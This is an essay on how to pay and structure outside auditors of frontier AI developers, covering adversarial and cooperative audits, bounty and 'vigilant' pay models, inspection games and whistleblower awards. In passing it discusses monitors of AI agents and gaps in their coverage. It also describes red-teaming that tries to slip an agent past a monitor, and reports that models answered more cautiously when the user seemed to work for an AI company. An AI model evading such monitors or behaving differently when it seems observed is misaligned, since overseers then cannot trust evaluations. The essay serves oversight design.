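# Incentives for auditors of AI developers: adversarial and cooperative oversight

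## What makes an audit of an AI developer adversarial or cooperative?

AI developers are companies that train advanced AI models, and frontier developers are the few that build the most capable ones. In an audit of an AI developer, a person or organization outside the company checks whether its safety claims are true and whether its conduct meets an agreed standard. The auditor reports to someone other than the company's management, such as the public, a regulator or the board. Accountants and safety inspectors have done comparable work in other industries for generations, but audits of AI developers began only a few years ago and are mostly voluntary.

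### What auditors examine, and why the company's word is not enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring a model, or the organisation behind it, against a standard.

The most familiar subject of an audit is the model. An auditor might test whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack or whether it deceives its users. Auditors can also examine the safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, systems that monitor AI agents, and security against theft of the model. They may also examine the developer's decisions, including who approved a release and on what evidence.

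Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests miss the damage a model can do inside the company long before the public gets it. They also miss the procedures on which much of the risk depends, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm. Auditors can also evaluate the company's own checks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation by its models. Company culture has had less attention. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

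Developers publish a good deal about their own safety work, but Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute that promotes outside audits, argues that companies should not grade their own homework, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) put it. Self-assessment can be unreliable even when everyone is honest, because the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release work for the company that profits from the release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date.

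Companies also cannot publish everything and let readers judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore receive conclusions without being able to see the grounds for them.

An outside reviewer can add to a developer's own risk assessment. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report that covered the risks of AI automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version along with extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

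In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigations but writes in her own name, argues that talk of verification is premature. She finds what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute, and thinks outsiders would do more good by producing and publishing evidence. If she is right, an auditor who confirms every claim a company makes may still tell the public little.

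The people who do this work are few. Brundage and colleagues put the specialised staff at a few hundred, most of them in nonprofits and government institutes. The main bodies in 2026 are these:

- METR tests models and reviews the risk reports that companies write.
- Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit lab, specialises in evaluations that look at a model's internal workings.
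- SecureBio assesses biological risks.
- Goodfire, a firm that studies how models work inside, is one of the four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.
- Accenture, the consulting firm, works as an evaluator for Anthropic.
- Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, tests models before release.
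- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work for the American government with far fewer resources.

Brundage's institute, AVERI, helps set standards and, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, does no audits itself. Most of the others call themselves evaluators or assessors. Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that full auditing, with deep access and agreed standards, did not yet exist. These bodies are auditors in the looser sense that they check a company and report to others.

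### Two words for four choices

Writers differ in what they mean by adversarial and by cooperative or collaborative audits. In *Algorithm Audits*, the computer scientist Christo Wilson distinguishes "permissionless" audits, which a company may not even know about, from audits that the company helps with. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes a very cooperative audit of a product made by pymetrics, a hiring-software company. Four university researchers and four pymetrics employees wrote the paper together. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses "collaborative audits" only for work by an outside team without safeguards against conflicts of interest, so its definition concerns the auditor's loyalties more than how much the company helps.

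Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, places audits on a scale of independence. At the far end are people with no contract with the company and "a more adversarial posture", who often lack the access they would need to check technical details. That is a fair description of much existing work. But a single scale suggests that contract, posture and access must move together, and they need not. Four separate choices lie behind the two words:

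1. Who selects the auditor, and who pays? The company may do both. So may a regulator, an insurer or an industry fund.
2. What is the auditor rewarded for? The fee may be flat, it may rise with each violation caught (bounty pay), or the auditor may forfeit it when a violation it should have found comes to light (vigilant pay).
3. How much access and trust does the company give? An auditor may see only what any customer sees, or may have a desk in the building and interviews with staff.
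4. What happens to the company after a bad finding? It may get advice and time to repair the fault, or a fine, or an order to hold back its next model.

### One finding, four changes

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these. A developer has promised the public that an automated monitor reviews everything its AI agents do inside the company. For forty days, the monitor covered only two thirds of the agents. The engineers knew, but the company did not disclose the gap. An auditor finds it in the logs.

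In one fully cooperative arrangement, the company chooses the auditor, pays her a flat fee, and gives her access to its offices, logs and engineers. She reports to the board, and the company has no deadline for fixing what she finds. This could work well. If she finds an agent that the company's monitor doesn't cover, that is detection, which means finding a failure that exists. If the engineers then extend the monitor before the agent does any harm, that is prevention, which means keeping a failure from occurring or from going on to cause damage. Detection doesn't guarantee prevention. Bogen has seen companies dismiss problems that assessments identified, and she recommends deciding in advance what a given conclusion will lead to.

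An auditor's independence depends partly on who selects and pays her. Suppose an AI company hires an auditor and will decide whether to hire her again. She has a conflict of interest, meaning a stake of her own in how the audit comes out. If her evidence shows that the company knowingly broke a promise, she might write only that coverage "was incomplete for a period." If a public agency hired her instead, and nothing else changed, she could report the broken promise without risking future work from the company. She would have gained some independence, which is the freedom to reach and report a conclusion without reward or punishment from anyone who has a stake in it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design audits for AI, calls independence the key to third-party auditing.

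According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), private auditors appointed by a public body have fewer conflicts of interest but may get less access to evidence. Public appointment does not remove every conflict, however. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether a big accounting firm would think carefully before publishing a negative report on a platform whose finances it also audits. Auditors can also have personal ties to developers, which are hard to avoid in a field of a few hundred people. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Yet in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to a man who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined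 after the investigation had ended.

If the company is again in charge of hiring, the auditor's incentives still depend on what she is paid for. Under bounty pay, she profits from reporting a gap and would have earned nothing by warning the engineers before it opened. Under vigilant pay, she keeps her fee unless someone else later exposes a gap she should have found.

Even a flat fee may not be neutral. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor whose pay does not depend on results may still suspect that future work or continued access does. A nonprofit that accepts no fee still needs access, because it would have nothing to publish otherwise. A company that can withdraw that access therefore has much the same influence as one that can withhold payment.

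If the auditor loses her badge and can use only the public product, she can still learn a great deal about how the model treats customers, but she will not discover this gap, because the monitor runs inside the company. Documents alone might not help her much either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents can be as useless as none, and that auditors need access to people above all.

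Close contact with a developer's staff also creates a risk of capture, in which an overseer drifts towards serving the interests of those it oversees. A conflict of interest can exist on the first day of an audit, whereas capture tends to build up over months of everyday contact, without bribery and perhaps without anyone noticing. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who are allowed to see evidence may also not be allowed to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

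If the auditor had her badge and flat fee again, and the company could again choose her, a law that fined developers for safety failures they knew about and hid would still change the company's incentives. The auditor would be as friendly as before, but the company would have a reason to keep the monitor running before she arrived. This is deterrence, which prevents failures because a company expects to be caught and penalized. An audit can therefore be cooperative on access and adversarial on consequences.

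An auditor's access and the threat of a fine can depend on each other. Say a company has promised to extend a monitor to its remaining agents, which would cost $2 million, and the fine for breaking the promise is $5 million. If the auditor's access gives her a 50% chance of finding the gap, breaking the promise costs the company $2.5 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will keep it. Without that access, her chance might fall to 5%, which lowers the average cost to $250,000 and makes it cheaper to leave the gap open. With access but no fine, breaking the promise costs the company nothing except embarrassment. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a market of private regulators for AI, also relies on companies responding to how likely a regulator is to detect unsafe behaviour.

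Critics see the lack of consequences as the weak point of the 2026 arrangements. Henry Papadatos, director of SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' disclosures are welcome but depend on goodwill. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That conclusion seems hasty, since a published finding can hurt a company even if the auditor has no legal power. Still, the company can decline to renew the agreement that allowed publication.

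If speaking frankly with an auditor can lead to a fine, engineers may stop doing so, and the auditor becomes less likely to find the next gap. Determining how strong this effect is would require empirical evidence.

### Adversarial testing is something else

An adversarial incentive gives the auditor a reason to want to find wrongdoing or mistakes by the company. Adversarial testing, often called red teaming, is a technique in which the tester attacks a system as a malicious user might, to see how it fails. The tester targets the model or its safeguards rather than the company, which may welcome the attack. Many companies red-team their own systems before a release.

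Computer security has long combined adversarial and cooperative attitudes. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks by combining small weaknesses, and the testers then help fix what they found. Brundage and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial methods can coexist with a collaborative relationship. In the invented case, the auditor might spend a day trying to slip an agent past the monitor while an engineer beside her repairs each weakness she finds, and neither would profit from the company's failure. An auditor paid by bounty would profit from it, but might spend the week reading meeting minutes for broken promises without attacking any system.

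An auditor on good terms with a company may still need to look like an ordinary customer. For example, people can misuse a model by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. An auditor testing whether the company would notice this learns little if her accounts get special treatment. The model may also treat her differently. Krywko reports that Transluce's researchers varied who the user appeared to be while keeping the task the same, and that the answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average. A cooperative company can help by giving the auditor accounts that neither its staff nor its model can recognise.

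## Should auditors be paid for catching failures or for preventing them?

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler described two ways an employer can motivate people who enforce the law, by penalising signs of weak enforcement or by rewarding success. According to *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), they preferred rewards. Bounty pay applies that preference to auditors. It gives an auditor a strong reason to look hard, and the government pays only if she finds something.

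The main argument against paying auditors of AI developers for catching failures comes from *Both eyes open*, a paper by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han of Teesside University. Good auditing deters companies from acting unsafely, but an auditor paid only for the failures she catches earns nothing once she has deterred everyone. Bova and his co-authors recommend vigilant pay instead, which she would still receive. They first applied the idea in 2023 to regulatory markets, in which AI developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators, and then to auditors in the 2024 version of the paper. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* credits the proposal for regulatory markets to Gillian Hadfield.

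### The model

The government in the model wants good audits but cannot tell a good auditor from a bad one. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in high quality. AI companies see her choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely.

The companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. In the paper's main example, an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% chance of disaster. Under the published payoffs, two safe companies can each expect 49 and two unsafe ones 30, so both do better if both are safe. But without effective auditing, a safe company with an unsafe rival loses the race and ends up at −1, having paid for safety and won nothing, so both companies skip safety work.

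Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for cases where companies take risks that society would rather they avoided. If skipping safety makes companies 1.5 times as fast, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to about 78%. Companies choose safety unprompted when the risk is higher than that. When it is lower, the gains from speed outweigh the danger, at least if only the companies' own gains and losses count.

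A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a bad auditor never does. A company that is caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe one. A good auditor therefore raises the expected payoff of a safe company with an unsafe rival from −1 to 39, and safety becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

However, being a good auditor costs 1 more than being a bad one. Before any government payment, a bad auditor makes a net profit of 0 and a good one makes −1. A flat payment to every auditor would not close this gap. If each received 1.2, the good auditor would make 0.2 and the bad one 1.2.

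The government therefore has to tie the payment to something it can observe. Under bounty pay, it gives the auditor 1.2 for catching unsafe behaviour. Under vigilant pay, it gives every auditor 1.2 and takes the money back if she fails to catch an unsafe company. The auditor's profit then depends on how the companies behave:

| What companies do | Bounty pay, good auditor | Bounty pay, bad auditor | Vigilant pay, good auditor | Vigilant pay, bad auditor |
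|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always act unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When all companies are unsafe, the good auditor does worse under vigilant pay than under bounty pay. This is apparently because she keeps the vigilant payment only if she catches both companies in the race, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

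Solving the game means working backwards from the last decision. In the dilemma zone, companies act safely if they see a good auditor and unsafely if they see a bad one, so an auditor who thinks ahead needs to consider only the bottom row. Under bounty pay, if she invests, the companies act safely, so she catches no one and loses 1. If she doesn't invest, the companies act unsafely, she fails to notice, and she breaks even. She therefore chooses to be a bad auditor. Under vigilant pay, if she invests, she keeps the payment and makes 0.2. If she doesn't invest, the companies act unsafely, the government takes its money back, and she is left with 0, so she chooses to invest.

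More generally, vigilant pay makes quality worthwhile when

g > (rₗ − rₕ) / (1 − pₗ²)

where g is the payment, rₗ and rₕ are the net profits of a bad and a good auditor before the payment, and pₗ is the bad auditor's detection rate. With the paper's numbers the right-hand side is 1, so the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of quality. It must be larger if bad auditors sometimes catch violations too, because they then keep some of the money. A payment of 1.2 stops working once a bad auditor's detection rate passes about 41%.

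Real auditors and companies may not reason this far ahead, so Bova and colleagues also modelled 50 auditors and 50 companies that learn by tending to copy more successful peers and very occasionally trying something new. They calculated how much time the market spends in each state in the long run. Under bounty pay, the market settles into a state with bad auditors and unsafe companies and almost never leaves it.

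Under vigilant pay, good auditors become common but not universal. One reason is that if companies come to act safely whoever audits them, a good auditor makes 0.2 and a bad one 1.2 (top row of the table). Auditors then stop investing in quality, which eventually lets unsafe behaviour return. Vigilant pay therefore has a similar problem to bounties, since it rewards quality only while some companies would misbehave under a bad auditor.

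### Variations on the model

If the government pays 20% of the money as bounties and the rest as vigilant pay, the market for good audits collapses, whereas a 10% share does only slight damage. This may be because the larger share leaves too little vigilant pay to cover the extra cost of quality, rather than because even a small bounty corrupts auditors, though the paper does not give this explanation. If the total stays at 1.2, a 20% bounty share leaves 0.96 as vigilant pay, just below the extra cost, while a 10% share leaves 1.08, just above it. If the total were 2, almost half could go to bounties before an auditor who thinks ahead stopped investing.

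The number of companies also matters. With 10 AI companies instead of 50, behaviour becomes noisier, and fewer auditors invest in quality in the dilemma zone, where society needs them to. Bova and colleagues conclude that auditing might then not be enough to protect society from large companies' systems. Having only 10 auditors makes no difference.

This result seems to count against vigilant pay, since only a few companies build frontier models. In the model, however, the number of companies affects only how they learn from one another. According to a footnote, large companies may be more forward-looking and less likely to learn by imitation. If so, the backward reasoning applies, and the number of companies matters less. The model leaves out collusion, which might be easier in a small group.

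In the model, auditing can also do harm by slowing companies down when society would prefer them to take the risk, which the paper calls overregulation. A higher detection rate is therefore not always better, and a rate of about 60% gave the best match between what companies did and what society wanted. Expected welfare jumps once the payment, g, passes 1, but falls again if the payment is so large that auditors keep investing where they cannot deter anyone. According to an appendix, they do so at a payment of 2, although the published payoffs imply a threshold of 2.78 (1 ÷ 0.36). The lower figure would make sense if an auditor had to catch only one unsafe company to keep her payment.

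In an illustrative example about large language models, Bova and colleagues suppose that the risk of disaster averages 50% and that skipping safety makes companies about four times as fast. They find that auditing would mostly overregulate, because in their model society would benefit from caution at that speed only if the risk were above 75%.

In the basic model, a 50% chance of disaster is of little concern because the disaster hurts only the company that causes it. Auditing improves welfare significantly more when the model also includes harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of having the technology as soon as possible. Once that harm is large enough, overregulation stops being an important concern. This version of the model is surely the relevant one for risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks.

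Harm to outsiders also affects the comparison with direct government regulation. In the model, a government inspectorate with the same 60% detection rate never becomes complacent, and it eliminates unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone, which private auditors fail to do. Bova and colleagues still prefer private auditors, because the inspectorate also punishes companies outside the zone. Private auditors who can't deter those companies lose their payments and stop trying, which limits overregulation. But the value of this advantage depends on how much it matters to avoid overregulation. If harm to outsiders is large, the model seems to favour the inspectorate, provided it can match private auditors' skill.

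A government could fine negligent auditors on top of taking back their payment. A fine of 5, about four times the payment, eliminates bad auditing in the model except where risks are lowest. But even a good auditor misses 40% of unsafe companies. If she expects to be fined for those misses, she may leave the market.

### Would a bigger bounty work?

The paper's main comparison is unfair to bounties in one respect, because the bounty it uses is too small to cover the cost of good auditing even if it deters nobody. This follows from calculations that use the paper's payoffs but do not appear in it. When every company is unsafe, a good auditor earns 0.72 (60% of the 1.2 bounty) and spends 1 on quality, for a loss of 0.28. The bounty must exceed 1.67 (1 ÷ 0.6) before deterrence can affect the auditor's choice. Bounties of 1.2 could therefore have failed in the simulation simply because they were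 too small.

Larger bounties don't solve the problem if companies see audit quality and respond to it fully. Even with a bounty of 10, a good auditor whose companies all behave makes −1. The theoretical argument therefore holds for auditors who think ahead, but is weaker for those who learn by imitation. With a bounty above 1.67, good auditors earn more than bad ones in a market full of unsafe companies, so they should spread until the companies react, and then become less common. Bova and colleagues' own payoffs therefore suggest that spending more on bounties might reduce risk some of the time, although the researchers say it cannot.

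A more important assumption is that companies can tell how good their auditor is. That seems plausible for an embedded evaluator who talks to engineers every day, but less so for someone who tests the public product through anonymous accounts, or for an auditor whose main skill is analysing logs at her own office.

If companies cannot see audit quality, the model becomes the classic inspection game, in which neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the company always acted safely, the auditor would save money by not investing. But if the auditor never invested, the company would cut corners, and a large enough bounty would then make investing profitable for her. In equilibrium, each side randomises with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

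With one company, bigger bounties reduce violations. If the bounty is g and the violation rate is q, the auditor pays 1 to invest and expects to earn 0.6 × g × q in bounties by doing so. She is indifferent when these are equal, so the violation rate is 1/(0.6g), which is 83% for a bounty of 2, 33% for a bounty of 5, and 17% for a bounty of 10.

Larger fines for companies let auditors invest less often but don't change how often companies break their promises, because the violation rate depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards. The company that saves $2 million by not extending its monitor, and faces a $5 million fine if the auditor catches it, is indifferent between keeping and breaking its promise when there is a two-thirds chance that the auditor is good (2/3 × 60% × $5 million = $2 million). If the fine doubles, that chance falls to one third.

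Vigilant pay has no advantage in this situation. Suppose the company's chance of being unsafe, q, stays the same whatever the auditor does, and p is her detection rate. Her average income before costs is:

- under bounty pay, g × q × p
- under vigilant pay, g × q × p + g × (1 − q)

Improving the auditor's detection rate raises her expected pay by the same amount under both schemes. Vigilant pay adds a term, g × (1 − q), that pays her for the company being safe. This term encourages good auditing only if good auditing makes the company safer, which requires the company to see audit quality and respond to it. Without that response, vigilant pay has no advantage, and the government pays more for the same effort.

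Bova and colleagues also object to bounties for practical reasons that do not depend on the model. An auditor who profits from violations may exaggerate or invent them, especially when there is little real misconduct to find. Many AI safety advocates work at AI companies, and hostility between companies and auditors could make it harder for the two sides to agree about risks.

Bounties can also be implicit. If auditors win trust and future work mainly by exposing companies, they face much the same incentives as if someone paid them per violation. A nonprofit that accepts no fees but depends on attention from donors and the press could face these incentives. The paper exempts bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws, because the company sets the reward and is generally not punished for the flaws they find.

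A reason to be cautious about *Both eyes open*'s case against mixing incentives is that its payoffs leave out false accusations of innocent companies, so they cannot show what penalties for such accusations would achieve. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* includes false accusations in its model of policing and finds that a balance of rewards for success and penalties for error minimises theft. Stronger penalties for wrongful arrest protect innocent people but can allow more crime. If the penalties are too weak, investigations get worse and deterrence falls.

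### Other models and experiments

Economists knew before the AI debate that rewarding enforcement could backfire. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) studied an inspection game in which the inspector moves first, as auditors do in the AI model. He found that stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations.

An inspector can also benefit from moving first, by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) finds that when the inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the other party acts legally as long as inspections remain. The difference presumably lies in what the inspector wants. An inspector who wants compliance will commit to enough inspections to secure it, whereas one who earns money from violations would rather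 commit to slightly too few.

This is easier to see when deterrence is a matter of degree. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) analysed an authority that sees how many offenders an inspector catches, but not how hard she looks or how many offenders there are. Potential offenders know their chance of being caught. In a simple version of the paper's example with 100 companies, a 30% detection rate leaves 70 companies breaking the rules, and the inspector catches 21 of them. A 70% detection rate leaves 30, and she again catches 21.

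A government that pays for catches can't distinguish these cases, and the inspector will choose the one that takes less work. No payment based on the number of catches can push her past the detection rate where catches peak, which is 50% in this example. At that rate, half the companies still break the rules, however much the government can spend. Doubling the fine doesn't help in this example, because it lowers the peak to a detection rate of 25% and the same half still break the rules. Bounties can therefore produce some deterrence but not a high level of it, which is a milder conclusion than that of *Both eyes open*.

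The effect reverses for inspectors who care strongly about preventing violations, as many people in nonprofit evaluation presumably do. Such an inspector already monitors more than would maximize her catches. A bounty lets her earn more by monitoring less, because more violations will occur and she will catch more of them. This can happen even if she cares about prevention as much as before. With suitable numbers, Buechel and Muehlheusser's formula gives a detection rate of 75% without a bounty and 62.5% with one, while violations rise from 25% to 37.5%.

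Bounties do better in experiments with real people. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, had 200 people play either citizens, who could steal from one another, or inspectors, who could pay to detect thieves. In theory, higher rewards for inspectors reduce theft without increasing inspections. In the experiment, theft did fall, but inspections also rose.

Theory also predicts that heavier punishments will reduce inspections and leave crime unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) concluded that punishment does deter crime, because people are less strategic than the theory requires. Large AI companies with legal and policy departments may be more strategic than laboratory volunteers, but probably still less so than the theory requires.

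*Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?* (Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to the AI model, with 447 participants in Paris. Each enforcer had 500 points and could spend 50 of them for a 50% chance of detecting a theft. A potential thief saw that decision and then chose how many points to take from a third player. Enforcers were about 30 percentage points more likely to spend the 50 points when they could keep the 250-point fine than when they received flat pay and the fine went to charity.

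Enforcers would have wasted their 50 points if investing had deterred everyone, but the fine was too small for that. A thief who took all 500 points kept half of them and lost an average of 125 in fines, so theft was still profitable and enforcers could expect to catch someone. The experiment suggests that bounties can motivate enforcers when deterrence is weak, but it does not test the case where the AI model predicts bounties will fail. It also compared bounties with flat pay, not with vigilant pay. Baumann and colleagues found that investment increased most among people with low scores on a questionnaire about morality, so bounties may also change who wants the job.

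### What vigilant pay demands of a government

A government can take back a payment only if it finds out what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the government to understand the most advanced AI systems and be able to monitor companies independently. In their payoff table, the government discovers every missed failure.

The paper doesn't work out what happens if the government discovers only some of the failures that bad auditors miss, but the calculation is simple. Suppose a single company acts safely only if its auditor is good. The good auditor makes g − 1. The bad auditor keeps her payment unless the government discovers the failure, which happens with probability d, so she makes g × (1 − d) on average. Being good is more profitable only if g × d is greater than 1. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the failures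 that bad auditors miss. If it discovered half of them, the payment would have to exceed 2, and if it discovered a tenth, the payment would have to exceed 10.

A government that could find 83% of hidden failures by itself would hardly need auditors. But it has more time than they do. A failure may come to light years later through an accident, a leak or a lawsuit, and the government could hold back part of the payment until then. With a fine of 5 on top of repayment, the government would need to discover only about 16% of missed failures. Some failures leave no trace, though. If a developer's monitor covers only some of its AI agents for forty days and nothing goes wrong, perhaps nobody outside the company will ever know.

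If auditing deters unsafe behaviour, there will be few incidents by which to tell good auditors from bad. Bova and colleagues suggest judging auditors by how well they spot small departures from safety standards, but warn that methods suited to small problems may not find large ones.

The government could also create something for the auditor to find. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) illustrates this with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check the till every night. If she pays him for reporting missing money, he can report it without looking, and if she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to look. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports money missing, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage.

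American airport security uses a similar method, superimposing images of bombs on X-ray screens and smuggling weapons past inspectors. In Gujarat, India, economists have tested a related scheme that pays pollution auditors for accuracy.

Planted failures address the central problem of bounty pay by giving auditors something to catch even when every company behaves. Suppose one audit in twenty contains a planted failure, and a good auditor finds it 60% of the time. A prize of just over 33 would cover the extra cost of quality, and the government would pay about 1 per audit on average. A developer could, for instance, leave one harmless test agent off its monitor at the government's request. But someone at the company would have to know and could warn the auditor. Rahman acknowledges that his contract is not robust to this kind of collusion.

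Reputation might provide another source of income that doesn't disappear when companies behave. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) presents a related model that includes AI users. Strict regulators gain from catching unsafe developers, but regulators also benefit when users trust and adopt AI. In one version, the users' decisions depend on the regulators' reputation. An auditor known for careful work could then earn something even from a report that finds no failures. This would work only if users could tell which auditors were careful, which the government in *Both eyes open* has difficulty doing.

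Auditors may not want vigilant pay. Bova and colleagues admit that it would be an odd business model if failing to detect unsafe behaviour could put the whole firm at risk. They avoid this difficulty by assuming that a bad auditor would make the same profit outside the market as inside it. In practice, a government might have to pay auditors more to get them to take part, and might also have to support new entrants so that a few large firms do not buy up the rest.

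*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) offers no solution to auditor capture and leaves it out of its model. A company may gain so much from being first to market with a new AI capability that it can reward a friendly auditor with more than any government would pay her for vigilance. The paper describes a similar trade-off in the wider literature, where a separately paid supervisor can make a promise to inspect more credible but also creates an opportunity for collusion.

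Adding another layer of oversight may not help. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models guardians who monitor one another, have no ethical motives and can strike corrupt deals with their neighbours in the chain. It finds that monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Real auditors do have ethical motives, so this conclusion is too pessimistic for them, but it suggests that vigilant pay relies on those motives more than its payoff table shows. Bova and colleagues hope that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of a large and varied group of auditors, but the auditing field is still small.

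## Where have rewards for exposing wrongdoing worked?

Rewards for exposing wrongdoing have worked better than models of bounty pay would suggest. In the year to September 2025, defendants accused of defrauding the US government settled or lost cases worth more than $6.8 billion, the highest annual total ever. More than $5.3 billion of this came from lawsuits that whistleblowers started, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Software companies also pay strangers to find security flaws in their products, apparently at a good price.

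### Letting enforcers keep the fine

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed letting private people and firms investigate offences, catch the offenders and take them to court. Enforcers who won would keep the entire fine, and those who lost would pay the defendant's legal costs, which would make false accusations expensive. Keeping the whole fine would also protect against bribery, since an enforcer who can earn $5 million from a conviction has no reason to accept $1 million to ignore the offence.

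*The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) points out that England used rewards to enforce the law for centuries. Parliament and town authorities paid bounties for the capture and conviction of offenders, the Crown split fines with whoever had enforced the law, and there were no public prosecutors. England gradually abandoned this system in the nineteenth century. Landes and Posner suspected that it had good reasons, and their main argument is that bounties can produce too much enforcement.

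Suppose an offence does $1 million of harm. If the authorities caught every offender, a fine of $1 million would be enough. But catching everyone is expensive, so a government might prefer to catch one offender in ten and fine those it catches $10 million each. The average penalty is the same, and the government saves most of the cost of enforcement. But if private enforcers keep the fines, they will be willing to spend up to $10 million on each catch. They will catch far more than one in ten, and the savings will disappear.

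The worry in *Both eyes open* is the opposite, that bounties produce too little enforcement. One reason for the difference is the number of enforcers. Landes and Posner assume many competing firms, each too small for its own catches to affect how many people offend, so none of them catches fewer offenders to keep crime high. In their model, a higher fine always raises the detection rate, even if it deters so many people that total catches fall and some enforcers go out of business. If crime rises by 20% for an outside reason, spending on enforcement also rises by 20%. Buechel and Muehlheusser, by contrast, studied a single inspector who foresees that strong deterrence would reduce her income. An auditor with exclusive access to an AI developer is in a similar position. The developer's thousands of employees are more like the competing firms, because any of them could report a violation and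 none controls how many occur.

### How whistleblower awards work

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the US government and share in what the government recovers. A company that loses pays three times the damage plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically gets 15% to 30%. Congress increased the incentives in 1986, and settlements and judgments since then exceed $85 billion. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these "qui tam" suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before. Most of the money in fiscal 2025 came from health care.

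The recent total may shrink. According to TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026), it includes large judgments under appeal, among them $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, none of which the government has collected yet.

The whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take it over. If the government declines, the whistleblower can proceed alone, but the government can still step in later and ask the court to dismiss the suit (Judge Willett, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, 2026). It did so in the case of Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine and challenged the integrity of the trials. The government argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be a burden to litigate. The appeals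 court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. This power screens out weak cases, but it also makes a whistleblower's prospects depend on the government in office, which might benefit an AI developer that the government relies on or wants to promote.

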